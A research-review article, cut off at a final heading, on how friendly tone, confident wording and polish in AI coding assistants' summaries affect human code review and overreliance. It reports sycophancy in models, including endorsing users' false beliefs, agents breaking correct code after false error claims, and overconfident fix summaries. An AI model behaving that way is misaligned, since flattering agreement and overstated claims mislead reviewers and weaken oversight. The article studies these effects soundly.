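# How the warmth and confidence of AI coding assistants affect human code review

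## Trust, reliance and review effort in AI-assisted programming

AI coding assistants are programs that use large language models to write, change and explain software from plain-language instructions. Early assistants, such as the first GitHub Copilot, suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. Many developers now also use coding agents, which plan a task, edit files and run commands over many steps with little human input. *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey by the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reported agent use of 59%, almost double the share in the site's previous annual survey.

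AI coding assistants make mistakes, so the people who use them have to decide how closely to check the code they produce. Along with the code, users read a good deal of prose, including summaries of changes, comments and answers to questions. This prose may be friendly or curt, confident or hesitant, and its tone may affect how carefully people review the code, even though it doesn't change the code's quality. Studies of this possible effect measure several different things, often calling them all "trust", so the terms need to be defined carefully.

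### From prompt to merged code

Work usually starts with a prompt, an instruction such as "some customers get their discount twice, please fix it". On GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, a project's maintainers can also assign a bug report to an agent. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes how Copilot responds to such a report by writing a change and opening a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change that waits for review before it joins the shared code. It contains a diff, which shows line by line what the change adds and removes, and a description, which the agent normally writes when the change is its own.

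A human reviewer then reads the diff, perhaps runs the code, and either approves the change or asks for corrections. Automated tests also run, often on a server that starts them whenever the proposal is updated. If the reviewer approves and the tests pass, someone merges the change into the code base, and users receive it with the next release.

In practice, 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review, according to a finding by Duma and colleagues cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026). Someone may have read some of these changes without leaving a record, for instance a developer who watched the agent work and saw no need to comment. Coding agents are widely used, though. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count in which 22% to 29% of about 128,000 active GitHub projects showed traces of them in February 2026.

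Developers' own accounts suggest that they check AI-generated code, but not completely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 56% said they inspected diffs and 38% said they relied on automated tests. In addition, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and any misreporting probably overstates their diligence.

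### Warmth, expressed confidence and polish

Warmth is friendliness in an assistant's wording, such as praise, emotional language, emojis and offers of further help. Expressed confidence is how certain the assistant sounds, which may differ from how likely it is to be right. A hedge is a phrase that signals uncertainty, such as "I am not sure, but". Polish is clean, idiomatic and well-explained presentation, whether or not the content is correct.

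Suppose that an online shop sometimes applies a discount code twice when a customer reloads the checkout page. An assistant writes a fix, and the same fix could arrive with any of these summaries:

| Style | Summary |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Changed the discount function to check whether the order already carries the code. Added a test for reloading the page. |
| Warm | Great catch, and thanks for the clear report! 😊 I changed the discount function to check whether the order already carries the code, and added a test for reloading the page. Happy to help with anything else! |
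| Confident | The double discount is completely fixed. The discount function now checks whether the order already carries the code, and the new test for reloading the page confirms it. |

Suppose the fix can fail when two requests arrive at the same instant. Both pass the check before either one records the code, and the customer still gets the discount twice. All three summaries omit this flaw, but only the confident one makes a claim that the flaw proves false. The extra words in the warm summary are about the user and the conversation, so they give a reviewer no reason to check the code less carefully.

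Confidence is a harder case because it could be useful evidence if the assistant were well calibrated, meaning that how sure it sounds matches how often it is right. A reviewer could reasonably spend less time on a change described as "completely fixed" if that description were nearly always true. Tidier variable names, a neat comment above the function and a well-formatted description could make any of the three versions look more polished, but the hole would remain.

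*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists humanlike language and confident tone among the features that can lead people to rely on a model too much. It warns that users may conflate "stylistic polish with epistemic reliability". This is a position paper based on earlier studies, mostly outside programming, so the warning is a hypothesis when applied to code review. It fits a complaint in the survey by Wu and colleagues, where 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

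### What reviewers do, find and accept

Review effort is the time and attention a person gives to code, and the checks they make, before deciding about it. Companies can log some of this. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports an experiment at Meta in late 2024 that recorded how long each change stayed in review and how long reviewers looked at it. Both figures rose by 5.5% when reviewers also saw AI-written patches responding to their comments, because reviewers felt obliged to check the patches too. The increase disappeared when the team collapsed the patches on reviewers' screens. Longer review times can therefore mean that reviewers had more to read, not necessarily that they read more closely.

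Counting comments has a similar weakness, since a raw count would mix instructions with scrutiny. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) therefore sorts comments into those that steer an agent, those about automation, and other human review. Effort can also vary by task. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of careful code reviewers often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a privileged command or reading a file of secrets, without close review.

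The detection rate is the share of real defects that a reviewer finds. Measuring it requires knowing how many defects the code contains, so experimenters plant them. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, put faults into short Python files and asked participants to review them. Outside the laboratory, nobody has a full list of the defects. Researchers can search for later repairs to merged code, as *Who Finishes the Job?* does, but this misses defects that nobody has noticed yet.

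Acceptance is the decision to use or merge what the assistant produced. It is the easiest of these outcomes to record because it takes the form of a keystroke in an editor or a merge on GitHub. In the data behind *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), developers had merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed agent pull requests (61%) in projects with at least 500 "stars" (GitHub's bookmarks). The merge rate alone does not show how many of those changes were good enough to merge. No human had commented on 1,249 of the 11,048 pull requests.

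Time spent, defects found and patches accepted can vary independently. A reviewer may spend an hour on the discount fix and miss the defect, or may find it in a minute and merge the fix anyway because the shop has few customers. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI models as reviewers and found that Claude Haiku, at its high effort setting, accepted 28 wrong patches, even though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. Human reviewers may not behave this way, but researchers who recorded only the verdicts would have counted all 28 as failures to notice the defect.

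### Why acceptance is a poor measure of trust

In this field, trust means a person's willingness to depend on an assistant despite the risk that it is wrong. Software researchers have often used the word without defining it. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) went through 2,670 papers published in leading software engineering conferences and journals between 2022 and 2024. Of the 58 that mentioned trust in the title or abstract, three defined it and one used an established model of trust. Some other work, including some by employees of companies that sell assistants, treated a high acceptance rate as trust.

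Mayer and colleagues' 1995 psychological model, which Baltes and colleagues recommend, defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". In this model, trust grows with the other party's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Applied to AI assistants, this suggests that friendly wording might affect trust mainly through perceived benevolence, and confident wording mainly through perceived ability. Lee and See, writing about automation in 2004, added that trust should be calibrated to what the system can do.

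On both accounts, trust is an attitude, while acceptance is a behaviour that also has other causes. A developer with a deadline in an hour may accept code she distrusts. The same gap appears on a large scale in *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), from the trade publication ADTmag, which reported that 84% of developers used or planned to use AI tools, while 46% distrusted their accuracy and only 33% trusted it. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that acceptance was associated with a developer's and a project's history of accepting suggestions, and even with older versions of the editing software, which is hard to read as a sign of trust. Yet it is easy to infer trust from acceptance. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) mentions that early-career developers accept more suggestions than senior ones and suggests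 this may show greater trust, but it could just as well reflect simpler tasks.

Programmers may also accept suggestions before checking them. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), 21 programmers used that year's Copilot and then labelled recordings of their own sessions. Verifying suggestions took up 22.4% of session time, more than any other activity. Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion intending to verify it later, so that they could see it with syntax highlighting or let Copilot finish the block. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had verified beforehand. The tool is old and the sample is small, but the habit persists, since developers in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) also described suggestions as drafts.

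Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the trust was deserved. Overreliance means accepting output when it is wrong, so a high acceptance rate alone doesn't establish it. Accepting 95% of an assistant's changes is sensible if 95% of them are right and the reviewer rejects the others. Developers can also depend on other checks instead of the assistant. Baltes and colleagues use the term "trust laundering" for developers who have little faith in the assistant but expect the tests and the next reviewer to catch its errors.

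Acceptance can still be useful for comparing groups. If an experimenter shows two groups the same defective code with different summaries, and one group accepts it more often, the summary has changed people's decisions. Baltes and colleagues themselves cite the argument that behavioural measures can work for such comparisons. But it remains unclear whether the group that accepted the code more often was more trusting, reviewed it less, or reviewed it and was persuaded.

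### When checking seems worthwhile

Checking costs time now and saves time later only if there is a defect and the check finds it. Someone who weighs one against the other will check when

**p × d × L > c**

where p is the believed chance of a defect, d the chance that checking finds it, L the cost of missing it and c the cost of checking.

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance of a defect and a 50% chance that a review would find it. A missed defect would take 10 hours to repair, and the review takes 30 minutes. The expected saving is 0.20 × 0.50 × 10 hours, or one hour, so the review is worth doing. If a cheerful, confident summary lowers the reviewer's estimate of the chance of a defect to 8%, the expected saving falls to 24 minutes. This is less than the 30 minutes the review takes, so the reviewer skips it.

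If the true chance of a defect is still 20%, skipping review wastes time overall. Across 100 such changes, it saves 50 hours but lets through 10 defects that review would have caught, which take up 100 hours. In this model, reviewers skip review only when they believe the chance of a defect is below 10%, so a summary that lowered their estimate from 20% to 12% would not change their behaviour. The same wording could therefore have a large effect on the review of routine changes near the threshold and almost none where the stakes are high.

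Experiments support the idea that people make such trade-offs. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Participants followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer paid more, and also when the AI's explanation was easier to check. These experiments varied L and c in the model, but they did not vary tone, and a maze is much simpler than a code base.

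Whether a review seems worthwhile depends on how much of a bug's harm the reviewer expects to bear. Baltes and colleagues point out that software bugs tend to surface late and often become someone else's problem. If the reviewer in the example expected to bear only 4 of the 10 hours, the expected saving would again be 24 minutes and the review would again seem pointless, even with no change in trust.

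Real reviewers decide how long to check as well as whether to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely than the last to reveal a defect. In one worked example, a defect takes an average of five minutes to find and 10 minutes to repair, while missing it wastes 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the error rate is above about 0.85%. When errors are common enough, a worker who believes they are ten times rarer than they are spends about 12 fewer minutes checking each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall because more defects escape. A worker who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes overall.

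Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that compared figures in short business briefs with the original filings. When told that the drafts contained errors one-tenth as often as they did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when it was given the true rate. The share of briefs in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5%. The result shows that the mechanism can operate, but it doesn't measure how strongly a friendly tone affects people, because a stated error rate is a much more direct signal and the reviewer was a model with explicit costs in its prompt.

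### Checking less and checking badly

In the model, style does harm by lowering p, so the reviewer stops looking or looks for less time. Style may also sway the judgment of someone who checks for as long as before. A reviewer who has just read that the double discount is "completely fixed" may open the diff, see that the function does check for an existing code, and not consider what happens when two requests arrive together. The true value of d has then dropped, but the reviewer still assumes the old one. If it dropped from 50% to 20% in the example, reviewers would still spend the full 50 hours on 100 changes but find 4 of the 20 defects instead of 10, and the drop would not be visible in a log of review time.

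Research on older forms of automation describes both patterns. Automation bias is the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition adopted in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017). This bias produces omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong recommendation. The related term complacency refers more narrowly to monitoring a system less often than one should. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites earlier work in which people who trusted a system more monitored it less effectively.

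The effect can be large. Lyell and colleagues gave 120 medical students nine prescribing tasks, each with one dangerous medicine in the list. Without any alerts, the students missed the danger in 49% of cases. When software flagged a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one, they missed the danger in 78% of cases and left out the safe medicine in 64%. The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong, were told to double-check every time and could open a reference work with one click.

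Some studies that Lyell and colleagues review link commission errors, in which people follow bad advice, to looking up less of the information that would have exposed it. In others, people looked at everything they needed and still followed the advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Findings about students responding to prescribing alerts may not transfer directly to programmers reading friendly messages, but the distinction also applies to experiments on style, which have to record both review effort and error detection. If both fall, people have probably stopped checking. If detection falls while effort holds steady, a reminder to spend more time on review is unlikely to help much.

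## Warm and friendly tone

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested the effect of friendliness by giving people the same chatbot answers to factual questions in different tones and recording what they checked and accepted. Searches of computer science preprints found no equivalent experiment on a coding assistant, so most of the evidence on warmth comes from outside programming.

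### The same answers in a warmer tone

Each of the 199 participants answered six obscure multiple-choice questions online, with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but some participants saw a chatbot answer that named Asian elephants. For each participant, three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. Participants earned a £0.10 bonus for each question they answered correctly.

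Each participant used either a neutral or a warm chatbot throughout, both built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers first generated one right and one wrong answer to each question in the neutral style, then had the warm chatbot rewrite those answers without changing their factual content. Every warm version opened with "Amazing question!", used emotional words and emojis, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further.

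Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, click a button that opened a Google search, or use any other site. A browser extension logged the pages they opened, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants' memory of what they checked.

The table gives the effect of warmth on each outcome as an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a ratio of 1 means warmth made no difference. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

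| Outcome | Odds ratio, warm vs neutral | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.9 | .030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 1.9 | 0.97 to 3.8 | .057 |
| Agreed with the chatbot, all questions | 1.6 | 0.94 to 2.7 | .077 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | 0.42 to 1.3 | .347 |
| Answered correctly, all questions | 1.2 | 0.89 to 1.6 | .225 |
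| Sent the chatbot a message | 0.49 | 0.09 to 2.5 | .388 |
| Opened another AI tool | 1.3 | 0.28 to 5.7 | .751 |
| Opened any other website | 0.55 | 0.10 to 3.1 | .502 |

The main finding, in the top row, is that warmth raised the log-odds of agreeing with a wrong answer by 0.72, which roughly doubles the odds. Someone who would accept a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot 40% of the time would accept it from the warm one about 58% of the time, though the interval is wide, from 42% to 72%.

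Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Taken at face value, this suggests that friendliness affects people's judgment without making them check less. Yazan and colleagues suggest that friendliness matters most when sources conflict. A participant who has found one website that supports the chatbot and another that contradicts it still has to choose, and they think a friendly tone makes the participant more likely to side with the chatbot.

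But the data on checking are too imprecise to show that effort stayed the same. Warmth could have cut the odds of opening an ordinary website by 90%, or tripled them. One reason is that checking depended largely on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 opened none.

Trust in chatbots predicted checking far better than tone did. A person one standard deviation above the average in trust had about one-fifteenth the odds of opening an ordinary website. The paper calls this prior trust, but participants rated it after the task. Some may have looked things up, caught the chatbot's errors and then reported lower trust, which could explain part of the link.

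The timing also affects the results for warmth, because the analysis compares people who reported equal trust. If the friendly tone raised trust, and that trust led people to check less, this comparison would hide part of the tone's effect.

### How much weight the result can bear

Of the eight p-values in the table, only .030 is below .05. If warmth had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would still be about one in three. The tests overlap, so that figure is only a rough guide. The researchers had predicted that warmth would increase agreement with the chatbot in general, and the direct test of that prediction gave p = .077.

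The paper emphasises agreement with wrong answers, but the estimated increase in agreement with right answers is almost as large. The simplest reading is that people agreed with the friendly chatbot somewhat more often whether or not it was right. If so, warmth would help when an assistant is usually right and do harm when it isn't.

People agreed with more wrong answers but did not become significantly less accurate. Each question had two other wrong options, so some participants may have switched from one wrong answer to another. The estimated effect on accuracy for these questions was also negative, and a larger study might have found it significant.

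The chatbots differed modestly in warmth. Participants rated the neutral one at 4.78 out of 7 and the warm one at 5.66, so the experiment compared a fairly friendly chatbot with a very friendly one. A curt chatbot might have produced a larger difference. The sample was also unusual, since most people abandoned the survey when they learned they had to install a browser extension.

Few participants thought that tone had influenced them. When asked how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth, three as a reason to trust it and four as a reason not to.

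### Training a model to be warm

Yazan and colleagues kept the content fixed, but a company that wants a friendlier assistant usually retrains the model or changes its standing instructions. Either can change the content as well as the tone.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) tested this on five models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o. The researchers took 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply more warmly without changing its meaning or factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned the five models, training them further on this small set of rewritten conversations.

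The warm models made more mistakes on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, the University of Oxford's summary of the research, gives the example of a user asking whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history" and presented the escape as a widely held belief supported by documents.

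The paper's headline increase in error rates is 10 to 30 percentage points. The average increase across models was smaller on plain questions, at 7.43 points, and rose to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. When users stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" in a question about the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The warm models were about 40% more likely to endorse such beliefs. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means affirming what a user believes whether or not it is correct.

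Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, also tended to reduce accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

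It isn't clear which part of "warmth" caused the errors. The training examples contained more empathy, informal language and validating language, and validation is close to agreement. A model that learned to validate people's feelings may also have learned to validate their claims. An assistant that only adds an emoji to each summary might not have this problem.

Warmth can make an assistant give more wrong answers and also make users more likely to accept them. Suppose a neutral assistant gives 10 wrong answers in every 100, and its users accept 40% of them, or 4. If warmth training raises the number of wrong answers to about 17, and the friendly tone raises the acceptance rate to 58%, users accept about 10. These figures combine two separate studies of factual questions, so they only illustrate how the effects could compound. A company could measure the change in wrong answers by testing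 its model alone, but would need an experiment with people to measure the change in acceptance.

### Follow-up studies on newer models

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute the Oxford explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and two newer small models, Qwen3-8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. One version of the training data had warm replies and another kept the original replies.

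The models trained on the unchanged replies deteriorated about as much as the warm models, and sometimes more. The DeepSeek model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 82% to 55% after training on the unchanged replies and to 59% after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the damage came from training on casual, multi-turn conversations that look nothing like the test questions.

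Both teams could be partly right. The Oxford cold-style control covered only the three largest models, while Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only small ones, which may lose abilities more easily. In the Oxford study, only the smallest model's general knowledge clearly suffered. The newer sycophancy test also had little room to show harm from warmth, because all three models sided with the user more than 90% of the time before fine-tuning.

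Shi and colleagues also found a loss of accuracy that fine-tuning can't explain. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its score on trivia questions fell from 73% to 62%. An instruction to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones avoided the loss. Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score, however, rose from 39% to 65% under the warm instruction. The researchers suspect that the longer, more detailed prompt helped it to reason.

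Another follow-up, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), reports that generic warmth training weakened models' safety behaviour, while a different method made them both warmer and safer. Warmth and compliance therefore don't have to rise together. None of the models fine-tuned in these studies were comparable to those behind the leading coding agents of late 2026, so the size of the effect in current products is unknown.

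### Friendliness and agreement in coding assistants

The searches found no experiment on warmth in coding assistants, but they did not cover the general web or the wider literature on programming education, where one may exist. Such an experiment would not be hard to set up. *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (2023) describes how IBM researchers made kindly, arrogant, confident and insecure versions of a programming assistant with only minor changes to its prompt. Two studies of AI-written code review feedback are closely related. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) adapted the tone to each developer's preferences, and *From Generic to Personalized* (2026) matched explanations to the reader's problem-solving style. Both also changed other features of the feedback, so neither can isolate the effect of friendliness.

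The closest experiment with programmers varied how much a chatbot agreed with them. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 undergraduates to debug two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Each student debugged one program with a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas and the other with a chatbot that corrected them, and had 10 to 15 minutes for each. The researchers scored the repaired programs on a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant all four errors were fixed.

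Students improved their programs by an average of 49% with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one. They relied on the two chatbots about equally often, but 47% of their interactions with the agreeing chatbot showed unhelpful overreliance, compared with 3% for the correcting one. One student asked about a problem the program didn't have, received code to fix it, and spent several rounds trying to make that code run.

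The students rated both chatbots as similarly helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 did not notice that one was more agreeable. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also suggests that people don't penalise this behaviour. The study did not involve programming, but its participants reported trusting a sycophantic model's performance 6% to 8% more than a non-sycophantic model's.

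The debugging experiment probably shows a larger gap than ordinary use would. Bo and colleagues encouraged students to share their own theories with the chatbot, which gave it many mistakes to endorse. A hidden step also compared each message with the solutions and told both chatbots what the student had got wrong, information that everyday assistants often lack. The experiment therefore compared a chatbot that corrected mistakes it had been told about with one that went along with them.

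The two chatbots did not differ in friendliness. In the paper's example, the correcting chatbot begins a reply with "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions", which is both warm and useful. In interviews, three students said they treated an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning sign, and one of them would have preferred a rude chatbot. Two others said a friendly tone encouraged them to ask questions. If programmers are similarly divided, an average effect near zero could hide real effects in both directions.

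A coding agent that agrees too readily can damage the code directly. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines agents that spoil correct work after being wrongly told it contains an error, and *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes agents that keep editing code when no change is needed. Each edit may look plausible, so a reviewer who examines them one at a time could approve them all. Both papers concern compliance, and an agent could be just as compliant in a completely neutral tone.

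### From factual questions to code

People can run code, unlike trivia answers, so a friendly summary should make little difference to how they judge a fix that crashes. Warmth is more likely to affect their judgment of defects that running the code doesn't reveal, such as the double discount that occurs only when two requests arrive at the same instant. The assistant's own test for reloading the page would pass, so the reviewer would have to find the problem by reading the code and reasoning about it.

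People who can run code may still misinterpret the results. The students in the debugging experiment could run their programs and see several measures of performance, yet many followed bad advice. They could see from the numbers that the program was performing badly, but not why. Similarly, participants in the warm chatbot experiment had a search button on every page, but almost a third never opened an ordinary website.

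Code reviewers may also know more about their subject than the participants in that experiment, who rated their familiarity with the question topics at about 2 on a scale of 1 to 7 and had little to go on except the chatbot and whatever they could find online. A developer who knows a code base well can judge a change directly, so tone should matter less. A developer who is new to the project, or who is reading an agent's work in an unfamiliar programming language, is closer to the participants' position.

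Daily use could strengthen or weaken the effect, and the study's single short session can't show which. Participants saw six answers from a chatbot they had never used before, whereas a developer may read dozens of cheerful summaries a day. Developers may soon stop noticing the cheerfulness, or they may build a rapport with the assistant that makes it harder to doubt.

The available results give little sign that warmth training makes models write worse code. Shi and colleagues tested their models on 164 short programming problems. Qwen3-8B solved 76% before fine-tuning and 63% after it, whether the fine-tuning was neutral or warm. The warm versions of the other two models did slightly better than the neutral ones, by 3 and 5 percentage points. In a separate test, the researchers added expressions of sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to programming problems, as a frustrated developer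 might. The share of problems solved changed by between −3 and +7 points, and the warm models did slightly better with the emotional messages than without them.

These problems involve writing a short function from a clear specification. They don't include a developer's mistaken theory about what is wrong, and the Oxford team found some of the largest effects on factual questions when users stated a mistaken belief. Suppose the developer at the online shop writes, "I think the browser is showing an old copy of the page, can you fix that?" An assistant that tends to endorse users' beliefs may write correct code to refresh the page and leave the discount function unchanged. The code would run and its tests could pass, and the developer who made the wrong diagnosis might also review the fix.

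## Expressed confidence and hedging

English has many ways to mark how sure a speaker is. "The bug is definitely in the discount function" contains a strengthener, "I think the bug is in the discount function" contains a hedge, and "it is most likely in the discount function" falls between the two. "The bug is in the discount function" has no marker, but Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) note in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that people tend to rely on such plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. An assistant that leaves out its doubts can therefore sound sure even without using a strengthener.

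### Why wording and correctness come apart

A language model generates "definitely" and "I think" in the same way as every other word, and nothing guarantees that these words match how likely it is to be right. Training may contribute to a mismatch. Rathi and colleagues cite the suggestion that people who rate answers during training prefer ones that sound certain. Another proposed cause is that most tests of AI models give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess scores at least as well. *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, a 2026 paper on how models communicate risk, cites work finding that models tend towards decisive answers and so hedge little.

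In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how informative models' unprompted hedges are. They gave five openly available models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version with the key reference removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" On the incomplete questions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Their guesses were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions.

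The wording hardly reflected the extra risk. When models answered wrongly, they hedged 27% of the time on incomplete questions and 22% on complete ones, a difference that could be chance. Across both versions, 75% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge was a weak sign of error. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging.

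Bug reports often omit details, such as when the bug occurs. Given the report "Some customers get their discount twice," an agent that guesses when this happens may state its guess as confidently as a confirmed diagnosis.

### Reliance on confident phrasing in four languages

Rathi and colleagues gave 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin to GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, all since superseded, and prompted them to say how sure they were. Speakers of each language rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and a classifier trained on those ratings labelled the Llama models' phrases. Among strongly worded answers, 15% of GPT-4o's were wrong, compared with 39% of the larger Llama model's and 49% of the smaller one's.

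The researchers then recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom also spoke English. Participants saw hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. When the opening was strongly worded, they relied on the AI 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

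The study multiplies the two rates to get a measure of risk:

**overreliance risk = share of strongly worded answers that are wrong × share of strongly worded answers that people rely on**

For GPT-4o in English, the risk was 11.3% × 66.3%, or about 7.5%. Out of 100 strongly worded answers, about 11 would be wrong, and people would rely on 7 or 8 of those. For the smaller Llama model in Japanese, the risk was 55%.

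The multiplication assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. That assumption suits this experiment, because participants never saw the answers. A code reviewer can see the code, though, and may reject some bad changes however confident the summary sounds. The measure also leaves out how often a model uses strong wording. GPT-4o hedged 59% of its Japanese answers, so its Japanese risk figure of 12% applies to fewer than half of them.

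The models' error rates are now out of date, but the reliance rates may be less so because they describe how people respond to phrases rather than to any particular model. The same people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, where hedging is common, than in English. Developers might similarly learn to ignore the hedges of an assistant that hedged every summary.

### Hedges that miss errors

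Hedges should help most when they appear on wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley tested this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (September 2026), using a puzzle in which a person tells an AI which pieces to place but can't see the board. In their experiment, 210 people read recorded sessions with GPT-4.1 and said whether they would accept each placement, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. The AI had chosen the wrong piece in 64% of these cases.

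With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78% of wrong placements and 79% of right ones, so they couldn't tell the two apart. Adding a precise description of the chosen piece gave participants something to compare with the instruction and cut acceptance of wrong placements to 57%, even though the AI sounded just as confident.

The researchers then added hedges to the described version in two ways. In one, they used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell significantly, from 59% to 34% (p = .014, corrected for multiple tests). In the other, they hedged wherever the model's reported uncertainty was high, which marked 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, while acceptance of the unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62%.

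The table applies these rates to 100 errors, half of them hedged. It gives the number that people would accept.

| | No hedges | With hedges |
|---|---|---|
| **Hedges placed using the answer key** | | |
| 50 hedged errors | 29.5 | 17 |
| 50 other errors | 25.5 | 18.5 |
| Total accepted | 55 | 35.5 |
| **Hedges placed using the model's uncertainty** | | |
| 50 hedged errors | 28.5 | 20.5 |
| 50 other errors | 28 | 31 |
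| Total accepted | 56.5 | 51.5 |

Hedges based on the model's uncertainty stop 8 of the errors they mark, but 3 more unmarked errors get through, so the net benefit is 5. Hedges based on the answer key prevent 19.5 errors.

The experiment doesn't establish that imperfect hedges make missed errors more dangerous. The rise from 56% to 62% may be chance, since the paper doesn't test it separately and reports no significant difference between the described version and the version with these imperfect hedges. A rise would most naturally be explained by people taking the absence of a hedge as reassurance, but when the hedges came from the answer key, acceptance of unhedged errors fell from 51% to 37%, as though the hedges had made people warier in general.

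False alarms may do more harm. When an imperfect hedge was attached to a correct placement, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%, though this result is based on only 13 placements. In code review, the harm from a false alarm would usually be the time spent checking a sound change.

The model's hedges in the study were also no better than chance at separating correct placements from errors. Errors made up 69% of the placements it hedged and 64% of all placements. An assistant that detected its own errors moderately well could hedge much more accurately.

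Poelitz and colleagues asked what people would do next, but did not record whether they checked anything. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) recorded checking by logging every link and web search. The study gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prepared GPT-4o-mini answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty information, while others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words.

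Participants checked less when they saw a score for each reasoning step. Their estimated chance of clicking a link fell from 56% to 32%, and of searching the web from 34% to 25%. Shading uncertain words left checking about the same but raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. A detailed account of an AI's doubts can apparently replace checking, perhaps because it looks as though someone has already checked.

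### Highlighting uncertain code

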